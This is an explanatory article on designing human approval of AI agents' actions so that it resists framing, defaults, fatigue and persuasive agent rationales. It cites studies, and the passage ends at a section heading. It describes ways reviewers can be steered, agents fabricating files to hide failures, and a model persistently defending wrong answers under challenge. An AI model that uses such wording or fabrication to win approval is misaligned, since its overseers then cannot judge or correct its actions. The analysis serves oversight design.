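# Designing human oversight of AI agents that resists framing and default effects

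## What does it mean for framing to bypass human oversight?

Human oversight of AI agents means giving a person the power to approve, block or correct what they do. An AI agent is a system built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. The agent carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as email, files, browsers or payments. Because those tools change things in the world, many agent systems pause before certain actions and send an approval request, a message that asks a person, called the reviewer, to allow one specific action.

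Reviewers mostly decide from a description of the action, and people can choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Framing bypasses oversight when the wording of a request, rather than the facts the reviewer is supposed to check, determines whether she approves it. This can happen even when she reviews every request and is able to block any of them.

### One request, two descriptions

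Take an invented case. A company uses an agent to look after its file server, and one night the disk is nearly full. The agent lists the largest folders, finds a set of old backups, searches for second copies, finds none, and drafts a command to delete the set. The record of those steps, with the tool calls and the reasons the model wrote down along the way, is the trace. The reviewer is an office manager with other work to do. She could open the trace, but what reaches her screen is a short message and two buttons. The message might read:

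> Free up 400 GB of storage. This deletes the backups from before 1 March. No other copies exist, and the deletion cannot be undone.

Or it might read:

> Permanently delete the only copies of the backups from before 1 March. This frees 400 GB of storage.

We call these descriptions A and B. Each states what the agent would delete, how old it is, that no second copy exists, that the deletion can't be undone and how much space it frees, so anyone could write one description from the other. The office manager also knows that the company must keep a full year of accounts and that some of those accounts exist only in the backups, so she should block the deletion whichever description she gets.

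If the two versions were cut down to their headlines, "free up storage" and "remove the only copies from before March", they would not be equivalent, because the first leaves out the most important fact, that no other copies exist. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* distinguishes equivalence framing, which describes identical facts from different angles, from emphasis framing, which stresses different facts that are all true. Real requests will often differ in emphasis, and an omission can easily do more damage than wording. But a reviewer who approves because nobody told her these were the only copies needs more information. The strict definition isolates a stranger case, in which the reviewer had every fact on the screen but would have answered differently if the sentences had come in another order.

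### Framing, defaults, anchors and automation bias

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by how the same decision-relevant facts are described. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at two universities to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme under which "200 people will be saved" and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, "400 people will die", and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain option. Saving 200 of the 600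 people means that 400 die, so the change in wording shifted support for the same programme by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation, prospect theory, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. "Saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths. Saving 200 then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain option beats a one-third chance of saving 600. "Die" sets the reference point at no deaths. Losing 400 then feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble looks better. In the backup request, description A prompts the office manager to start from a full disk and count the space as a gain, while description B prompts her to start from the backups she has and count them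 as a loss.

The disease problem is an imperfect guide to approvals for two reasons. First, its two versions are less equal than they look. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* explains that "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, whereas the gamble spells out both of its outcomes, and that adding the missing information to the certain option radically changes the effect. That is why the two backup messages list every fact in full. Second, an approval request usually offers a plain yes or no, with no gamble as the alternative. This is closer to attribute framing, in which one quality of one thing is described either positively or negatively. In the usual examples, cited in Sher and McKenzie's reference entry *Framing Effects*, people rate beef higher when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat", and they give more money to research teams whose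 record is presented as a success rate than to teams whose identical record is presented as a failure rate.

Splitting a decision into parts also frames it, and agents work in steps. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73 per cent) chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3 per cent chose the opposite pair, which is strictly better because it has the same chances of winning and losing but leaves people $10 better off either way. When another 86 people saw each of these pairs combined into a single bet, all of them chose the better one. A reviewer who approves an agent's steps one by one is in the same position as the first group. A study of bets can't show whether she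 would make the same mistake with file deletions, but the mechanism doesn't depend on money.

A default effect is a bias toward whichever option takes the least effort or happens if the person does nothing. If the office manager is at lunch and doesn't answer within ten minutes, her silence counts as approval if the server then deletes the backups, and as a block if it cancels the deletion. When she is at her desk, a pre-selected "Approve" that she can confirm by pressing Enter has a similar effect.

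Anchoring occurs when an early number or verdict pulls later judgements towards it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant is likely to reoffend. The prediction makes a matching verdict more likely because it draws the judge's attention to details that fit. A line reading "risk score: 2 out of 10" at the top of the backup request could anchor the reviewer in the same way.

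Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output too readily and to overlook evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues note that it is most likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to focus on other things. If nothing goes wrong for long enough, this habit can turn into what automation researchers call learned carelessness.

A single message can contain all of these. A pre-selected button, a low risk score, a year of trouble-free service and a headline that leads with the benefit would all push the office manager in the same direction. An experiment that varied only the headline would detect only the headline's part of the combined effect.

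### The framing shift and the two approval rates

The framing shift puts a number on that share. It is the difference in approval rate between two descriptions of the same action that carry the same decision-relevant facts:

framing shift = P(approve | description A) − P(approve | description B)

If 80 per cent of reviewers approve the backup deletion under description A and 55 per cent under description B, the shift is 25 percentage points. A shift of zero means the wording made no difference on average.

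However, a reviewer who approves everything, blocks everything or tosses a coin also has a framing shift of zero. Two other measures distinguish these reviewers from competent ones. The unsafe approval rate is the share of requests that should be blocked but are approved. The legitimate approval rate is the share of requests that should be approved and are approved. The figures below are invented.

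| Reviewer | Framing shift | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 points | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks everything | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully, slightly swayed by wording | 6 points | 8% | 93% |

Most organisations would want the person in the last row, who is the only one with a framing shift above zero.

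The overall approval rate can also conceal a large framing shift. Let b be the share of requests that a reviewer should block, U the unsafe approval rate and L the legitimate approval rate. The overall approval rate is then b × U + (1 − b) × L. Suppose that 2 per cent of requests should be blocked, and that a flattering description raises U by 40 points but leaves L unchanged. The overall approval rate rises by only 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 of a point, which could easily be mistaken for noise, even though the reviewer now approves far more of the requests she should block. Evaluators therefore need to calculate the framing shift separately for requests that should be blocked and requests that should be approved.

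*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in. Signal detection theory separates how well someone tells danger from safety from how much evidence they require before acting. A description that raises both U and L has made the reviewer more lenient, while one that raises only U has made bad requests look more like good ones. A stricter approval rule might correct the leniency, but in the second case it would also reject legitimate work.

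### Is it a mistake to respond to the wording?

A serious objection to treating every framing effect as a failure is that people choose their words for reasons, and a listener can learn something from the choice. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that two logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information. They are information equivalent only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?* gives the example of a 500 ml glass holding 250 ml of water. Speakers are more likely to call it half full if it was empty before than if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half full" can infer that it was probably empty before. Similarly, people are more inclined to quote a research team's success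 rate when the team impresses them.

Later work has strengthened the case. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which asserts equality but casts boys as the standard. In two experiments with 1,593 people, participants who were better at picking up implied meanings were more likely to conclude that the group used as the standard had more ability. Careless reading does not explain that result. In a review of research on linguistic framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe framing effects as a sensible response to messages that convey different information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add that participants often see nothing unreasonable in answering differently to different frames, and that hearing the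 arguments on both sides barely changes their view. *Framing Effects* leaves open how far this extends to choices between a sure thing and a gamble, such as the disease problem.

The objection is serious in the backup example. If a trusted colleague wrote "permanently delete the only copies", the office manager would be right to read it as a warning. If the colleague wrote "free up 400 GB", she could fairly conclude that someone who knows the server considers the deletion routine.

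The inference works only while the describer's wording varies with the danger. Suppose the colleague leads with the benefit for 80 per cent of harmless deletions and 20 per cent of harmful ones. When the reviewer sees that wording, she should multiply her odds that the deletion is harmless by 80/20, or four. Now suppose the describer gains from approval and leads with the benefit 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the deletion is harmful. The multiplier is then 95/95, or one, so her odds should not change. If she still multiplies by four, she will overestimate the odds that the deletion is harmless, and the describer can use her otherwise sound habit to win approval.

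People can sometimes adjust to framing when the person choosing the frame gains from misleading them. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, had 73 pairs of students play a guessing game in which one player chose how to describe something and the other drew a conclusion from the description. For the first 16 rounds, both players scored when the guess was right. The describers chose informative frames, and the guessers used them. For the next 16 rounds, the describer scored only when the guess was wrong. The describers' choice of frame then no longer depended on the facts, and the guessers stopped drawing different conclusions from different frames.

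Reviewers of AI agents work under much worse conditions for that kind of learning. The players knew that their interests were opposed and saw feedback after each round. An agent does what its reviewer wants on most requests but not on all, and nobody marks the exceptions in advance. The office manager may not find out for months that a deletion was a mistake. She shouldn't necessarily ignore the wording either, because it is useful if it becomes more alarming as the danger rises. To judge whether it does, she would need to know how the system produces its wording, and she usually doesn't. A reviewer whose decision changes with the framing may therefore have reasoned well, but part of the decision has passed to whoever or whatever writes the description, which is a defect in oversight.

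### Bypass without intent

Framing can bypass oversight even if the agent doesn't mean to deceive. A programmer may have written the message template long ago and put the purpose of the action first because it read better. A model that learned to write from cheerful product announcements may lead with benefits because those announcements usually did. If training rewards finished tasks, it also strengthens whatever phrasing tends to win approval, since a blocked task never finishes. In that sense a describer can "gain from approval" without wanting anything, because the condition concerns what shaped the wording. Intent might affect how inventive the wording becomes, but it doesn't change what happens to the office manager's backups.

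### What effective oversight requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. To work out what "effective" means, Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions. The overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can change what happens; a stop button that does nothing doesn't give her this. She needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation and of what her options would do. She needs self-control, so that she can settle on a course of action and follow it through, which severe fatigue or monotonous work may prevent. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

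Gaube and colleagues build on this list and turn it into preconditions for monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds when the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds when the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and when a workable action exists that doesn't take too much time, effort or money. They judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe, so a log full of human approvals doesn't by itself show that oversight works.

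Both backup messages put every fact on the screen, so availability is not the problem. Their wording affects interpretation, and perhaps detection if the office manager reads only the first line. Defaults mainly affect intervention. Sterz and colleagues note, for example, that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad output stand if they doubt they can justify the override. Similarly, if "Approve" takes one click and "Block" opens a form, the backups could be lost even though the screen states every fact about them correctly.

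## How strongly do wording, defaults and repetition move reviewers?

The 25-point framing shift in the backup example was invented. Real effects range from almost nothing to more than 25 points, depending on whether the change is to the wording of a request, the outcome if the reviewer makes no effort, or the number of similar requests she has already answered. Researchers have tested effort and repetition on people who check the work of AI systems. They have hardly tested wording on its own with these people, so we have to estimate its likely effect from studies in other settings.

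### Effect sizes outside AI

Psychologists usually report these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Kühberger (1998), in *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, pooled 230 effects from 136 papers on risky-choice framing and found an average d of 0.31. The 50-point swing in the original disease experiment corresponds to a d of about 1.4, so that experiment is a poor guide to the typical effect.

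Averages of this kind can exaggerate an effect because journals prefer positive results, and studies that find nothing may go unpublished. Steiger and Kühberger (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect*, reanalysed the 1998 data with a method that corrects for this and got a higher figure, 0.52. They also found that the effect varied so much between versions of the task that it made little sense to speak of a single framing effect. Publication bias therefore probably doesn't explain away risky-choice framing, but neither average applies directly to approval requests.

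The published average effect is larger for defaults. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found a d of 0.68. Several studies found no clear effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Reviewers could easily take a highlighted "Approve" button as a recommendation if they assume that whoever built the screen considers approval normal.

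*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) calls the default effect one of the most robust in the literature on nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options. But researchers disagree about how much publication bias affects that literature. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds and reported an average effect size (d) of 0.43. In reply, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) applied a stronger correction to the same data and found an average of only 0.04.

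The correction seriously weakens the claim that nudges work in general. It is weaker evidence against any one nudge, because the average mixes reminders, labels, defaults and many other types, and Maier and colleagues accepted that some of these may work. Mertens and colleagues had found the largest effects for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults. It seems reasonable to believe that defaults matter and to treat 0.68 as closer to a ceiling than to a best guess.

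The table converts three of the average effect sizes (d) into approval percentages, which are easier to picture. The conversion assumes that each reviewer's inclination to approve follows a bell curve, that she approves when it passes a threshold, and that a friendlier description or default shifts the whole curve up by d standard deviations. The percentages are calculated from these assumptions, and nobody has measured them on approval requests.

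| Effect | Approval rises from 10% to | from 50% to | from 97% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges, corrected by Maier and colleagues (d = 0.04) | 10.7% | 51.6% | 97.3% |
| Risky-choice framing, Kühberger (d = 0.31) | 16.6% | 62.2% | 98.6% |
| Defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues (d = 0.68) | 27.4% | 75.2% | 99.5% |

A given push from wording, defaults or repetition changes approval rates most when reviewers are undecided, but it also matters a good deal when reviewers approve few requests. With a framing effect of 0.31, a careful team that approves 10 per cent of the requests it should block would approve about 17 per cent of them, or about two thirds more harmful actions. The same effect would add less than two percentage points to the approval rate for requests that nearly everyone already approves.

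### Consent dialogs and browser warnings

In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) ran the closest test of approval-screen wording from before AI agents. They showed a consent dialog in twelve versions to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. To their surprise, polite requests and button labels that stressed that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to agree. People accepted the dialog more readily the more it resembled a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence screens had taught people to click "accept" on anything that looked like one.

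Part of the wording effect may be sensible. Users can infer from "You may take part" that refusing carries no penalty, but they can't infer this from a curt "I accept". Sher and McKenzie call this kind of difference information leakage. The effect of resemblance is harder to defend, since a familiar layout gives users no information about the terms. An office manager who sees forty approval requests a week in one template may click in response to the template before the wording has any effect.

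Evidence from browser warnings is more hopeful. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used Firefox and Chrome data on more than 25 million warnings shown during ordinary browsing. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, so users heeded most of them. But they clicked through a third of the warnings about a site's security certificate in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome.

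That gap of nearly 40 points can't be attributed to framing alone, because the two warnings differed in layout and the number of clicks needed to proceed as well as in wording, and the two browsers had different users. It does rule out the idea that people ignore all security prompts regardless of design.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) isolated one part of a default, the effort of rejecting it. They gave 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure above each table was, "according to the AI", the company's emissions for a certain year and category, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the AI's answers by hand so that they could control which ones were wrong.

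Workers could accept an AI answer with one click. A randomly chosen half could also reject it with one click, but the other half also had to find the right value in the table and type it in. Acceptance therefore worked as a default for this second group, although nothing on the screen was pre-selected. Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, in which four of the AI's answers were wrong and three were right.

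Workers who had to supply a correction rejected fewer answers, both wrong and right. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66 for the other workers. When a statistical model adjusted for the workers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task, the fall in corrections remained but the difference in accuracy disappeared.

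If we treat accepting an answer as approving a request, the extra effort raised both the unsafe and the legitimate approval rate, so it made people more lenient but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would see no problem, and with agents it might even see an improvement, because far fewer than four in seven requests are harmful. If 2 per cent of requests deserve blocking and a form behind the "Block" button raises both approval rates by 5 points, accuracy rises by 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 5, or 4.8 points, even though the reviewer approves more harmful actions.

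*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern when the AI's output was a recommendation. Users' performance didn't change, but they became more lenient. People who knew more about the task discriminated better but were no less lenient.

The effort effect was small compared with the effect of how difficult the errors were. Workers caught 82 per cent of spelling mistakes such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Whether the first three answers were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference, and neither did offering a bonus to the most accurate workers.

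Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more: those who were sceptical of it caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct answers. A task of ten tables is too short to cause much fatigue, and these workers lost nothing if they were wrong. Someone who must fill in a form to stop a colleague's agent while the colleague waits may feel the effort more.

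### Supervising an agent on a manipulative page

Pressure on reviewers can come from the website the agent is using as well as from the approval screen. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built websites that each contained one of 16 dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data, a confusing double negative and a false claim that stock is running out. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone. In another eight, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser-using agent, and could let the recording run to show approval or skip it to show disagreement.

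Supervision helped most where people alone did badly. The figures below are the percentages of participants who avoided the manipulation.

| Dark pattern | Alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pre-selected setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| False claim about what others chose | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

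Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced susceptibility in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows lower susceptibility in ten, no difference in four and higher susceptibility in two. Each percentage is based on about eleven people, so one person changes it by roughly nine points, which makes the individual comparisons weak. The most interesting comparison is the large improvement on pre-selected settings, since two thirds of the people working alone left the harmful default in place.

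That gain was not all due to the supervisors. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator stopped and asked for confirmation when it encountered the pre-selected setting without a supervisor. Participants also tended to end a task as soon as the agent did something they didn't expect, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping early avoids manipulation whether or not the person has noticed any, but it would also block legitimate work. The study can't show how much, because every website in it contained manipulation.

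Supervising the agent made participants less attentive. In 66 per cent of the responses after supervised tasks, participants reported noticing no manipulation, compared with 59 per cent after tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had picked. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and thirteen had to guess why it had made its choices. Supervisors who see only what the agent did cannot easily judge whether a better option was available.

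Agents can also pass a website's defaults on to the reviewer. Two of the other models that Tang and colleagues tested mentioned the pre-ticked data-sharing box in their written reasoning but left it ticked, because unticking it wasn't part of the task. If the approval request then reads only "complete the purchase", a reviewer who approves it also accepts the data sharing without being told about it.

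### Repetition and approval fatigue

A reviewer rarely sees just one request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 software practitioners in interviews how they handle permission requests from coding agents, then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those, 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring."

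These are self-reports, and probably flattering ones. In the same survey, 70.1 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions, noticeably more than said they read the requests carefully. But 76.6 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to ration attention as long as dangerous requests look dangerous, which depends heavily on how the agent system words and labels them.

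Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files, taken from bug trackers, forums, social media, blogs and a vulnerability database. They judged that the burden of review contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports fall into both groups.

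An approval prompt can convey little about what it authorises. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Better wording would not show the reviewer what that code does.

We can't estimate how often review fails from these reports, because people post when something has gone wrong and nobody counted the requests that went well. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 point out a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. The reviewer also wasn't the most common weak point. Zhong and colleagues found failures of the model in 168 reports, and failures of the harness, the program that carries out the agent's commands and is supposed to restrain it, in 218.

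*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for fatigue in the behaviour of people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Declining scrutiny could explain this, but so could better code or reviewers having learned which agents to trust.

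To separate these explanations, the study compared how approval changed for each agent among 108 people who had reviewed more than one. If only one agent had improved, approval should have risen mainly for that agent. The comparison can't rule out that all the agents improved at the same time, which would not be surprising in recent years.

### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Anthropic doesn't say that it measured both figures in the same way, so the difference isn't evidence that users became more careless.

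Neither figure alone shows that users review badly. If 3 per cent of prompts deserve rejection, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent of prompts and has an unsafe approval rate of zero. A reviewer who rejects 3 per cent of prompts at random also approves 97 per cent, but has an unsafe approval rate of 97 per cent.

The rate also depends on which requests reach a person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that coding agents differ in which actions need approval and that developers can approve some kinds in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing certain shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Both practices remove actions from the count that the user would almost certainly have approved. The 97 per cent therefore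 understates how much users let through, and it does not measure how much of that they should have stopped.

Anthropic reads the figure as a sign that many people click reflexively. By contrast, it notes that users reject 39 per cent of plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude Code sometimes presents for approval. This shows that users are willing to say no to the agent, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a revision.

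A test with known right answers is far more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of the testers, 143 blocked the command and 910 (86.4 per cent) approved it. They blocked about 17 per cent of the commands planted early in a session and about 5 per cent of those planted after 50 or more prompts.

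This is the most direct evidence that repetition wears reviewers down, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. The testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. If Anthropic didn't place the dangerous prompt at random, those who met it after 50 prompts may have been people who click fast. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and it doesn't report how often the testers approved the harmless prompts. Even so, only a very large correction would turn 13.6 per cent into adequate review.

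### The missing measurement

None of this evidence isolates the effect of wording. That would take an experiment that changes only the phrasing of a request, the pre-selected button or a label such as "recommended", and such experiments on agent approvals seem to be very scarce.

The closest studies don't test how a request's wording or defaults affect human reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions on one of four screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts, one in chronological order and the other linked to their combined consequence. These two screens differed only in presentation, but they tested the organisation of a whole body of evidence rather than the wording of a request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) deliberately gave every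 participant the same action descriptions and varied which actions triggered a prompt. *A Dual-Process Perspective* tests defaults, but on agents rather than their human supervisors.

Any estimate of how much framing alone shifts approval of agents' requests is therefore an inference from studies of disease problems, consent dialogs and data checking. A d of around 0.3 is a reasonable starting guess for a reviewer who reads the request, and it would raise an unsafe approval rate of 10 per cent to about 17 per cent. The same shift would add only about 6 points for reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who already approve 86 per cent of dangerous commands.

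The true effect of wording could be even smaller for tired reviewers, who may not read the text, though a highlighted button or familiar template might still influence them. The effect could also be larger, because most framing experiments compare two phrasings written by a researcher, whereas an agent's training may already have favoured phrasing that wins approval. An agent can also add a persuasive account of its own work, which goes beyond framing because it introduces new claims.

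## Can an agent's own account of its work steer the reviewer?

It probably can. In experiments outside agent approval, adding a written rationale to an AI's recommendation made people follow it more often without making their decisions better. The same may hold for approval requests, most of which include some account of what the agent did and why. Suppose the agent adds this to the backup request:

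> The disk is 97 per cent full, and tonight's jobs will fail without more space. I compared the largest folders, and the backups from before 1 March are the safest to remove.

The message frames the deletion in four ways. It selects facts, covering the disk but omitting the accounts. It puts the deadline first. It gives the purpose as keeping tonight's jobs running, which makes the deletion look like maintenance. It also expresses confidence with the word "safest", although the trace shows only that the agent compared folder sizes and looked for second copies.

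The message adds new claims, some of which may be true and useful, so a higher approval rate doesn't by itself show that the message misled the office manager. An informative message helps her approve more of the requests she should approve or fewer of those she should block, while a merely persuasive one leads her to approve more of both kinds.

An agent's account can also be false. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid failures by giving unsupported results or fabricating files. It also cites a finding that experienced developers tend to treat a coding agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do.

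### What a rationale adds to a recommendation

The most relevant field experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, asked 72 experts and 156 less experienced screeners to pass or fail 48 real applications to a health competition. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: alone, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with those recommendations plus a short written rationale for each. They had a timed limit of two and a half minutes per application.

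Three of the five criteria were factual, such as whether a prototype existed. The other two required judgement, such as whether the application was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. The table shows the percentage of applications that screeners passed, calculated from the study's basic statistical models.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Screener alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
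|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on a judgement criterion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Rationales made a clear difference only in the last row, where they moved screeners about 12 points further towards the AI's view. Experts in that row resisted them no more than the other screeners did.

The versions of the study differ on whether following the AI more closely led to better choices. In the first, screeners who saw bare recommendations picked better applications, as rated by outside judges, than either of the other groups. The abstract of a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both AI groups did better than people alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports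 that in the newest version, only bare recommendations improved choices, and rationales led screeners to reject more applications that an expert panel wanted to advance. None of the versions finds that rationales improved choices over bare recommendations.

When GPT-4 recommended "pass" (the first row of the table), its rationale added nothing. That is a fair reason to doubt that an agent's account would sway its reviewer, since an agent that asks for approval is in effect recommending "pass". But most of those applications were ones they already liked, so few screeners needed persuading. The office manager, who would block the deletion if she thought it through, is more like the screeners in the last row, who mostly disagreed with the AI until they saw its recommendation. GPT-4 was arguing for rejection there, though, and judging other people's work, so the experiment doesn't show that an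 agent's argument for its own action would have a 12-point effect.

A second experiment varied how persuasive the AI's explanation was. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

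The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. People who read the neutral version followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. An exploratory analysis found that much of this extra agreement came on cases where the AI was wrong, though that finding is less certain. More forceful language did not work better, and reliance seemed to taper off with the extreme version. If this carries over to agents, a reviewer who guards against pushy language is watching for the wrong thing, because the plain, reasonable explanation increased reliance at least as much.

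These participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which should have helped them discount bad explanations. Reviewers of agents rarely get such feedback. But reviewers can at least open the trace, while the participants could not look anything up. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a similar result in medicine, from a study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

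### When the reviewer pushes back

A careful reviewer might respond to a doubtful request by questioning the agent. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the model usually defended its original answer when consultants probed it. It first produced more supporting figures, then apologies and reassurance, and finally a wider mix of arguments, without changing its conclusion. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, not 72, possibly because only some of them challenged the model.

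This is good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote but much weaker evidence of how it affected people. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds, or how many would have done so after a shorter reply. Some of the persistence may also be reasonable. Someone who asks for a justification should expect one, and a model should defend a correct answer, but the replies also defended wrong ones.

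The consultants were working through an open-ended problem in a long conversation, while most approval prompts ask for a quick yes or no about one action. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and developers may since have trained this habit out of newer models or replaced it with the opposite fault of giving in too easily. Political and commercial persuasion resembles approvals even less. Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found language models about as persuasive as people, but shifting someone's opinion is easier than getting them to authorise an action they are responsible for.

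In all these settings, the reviewer's question is answered by the same model whose judgement is in doubt. If the office manager asks "Are you sure these are safe to delete?", the model may search the server again, or it may reply with only more argument. She can tell which it did by asking for something she can check outside the conversation, as the researchers also recommend.

### How training on approval can reward the account

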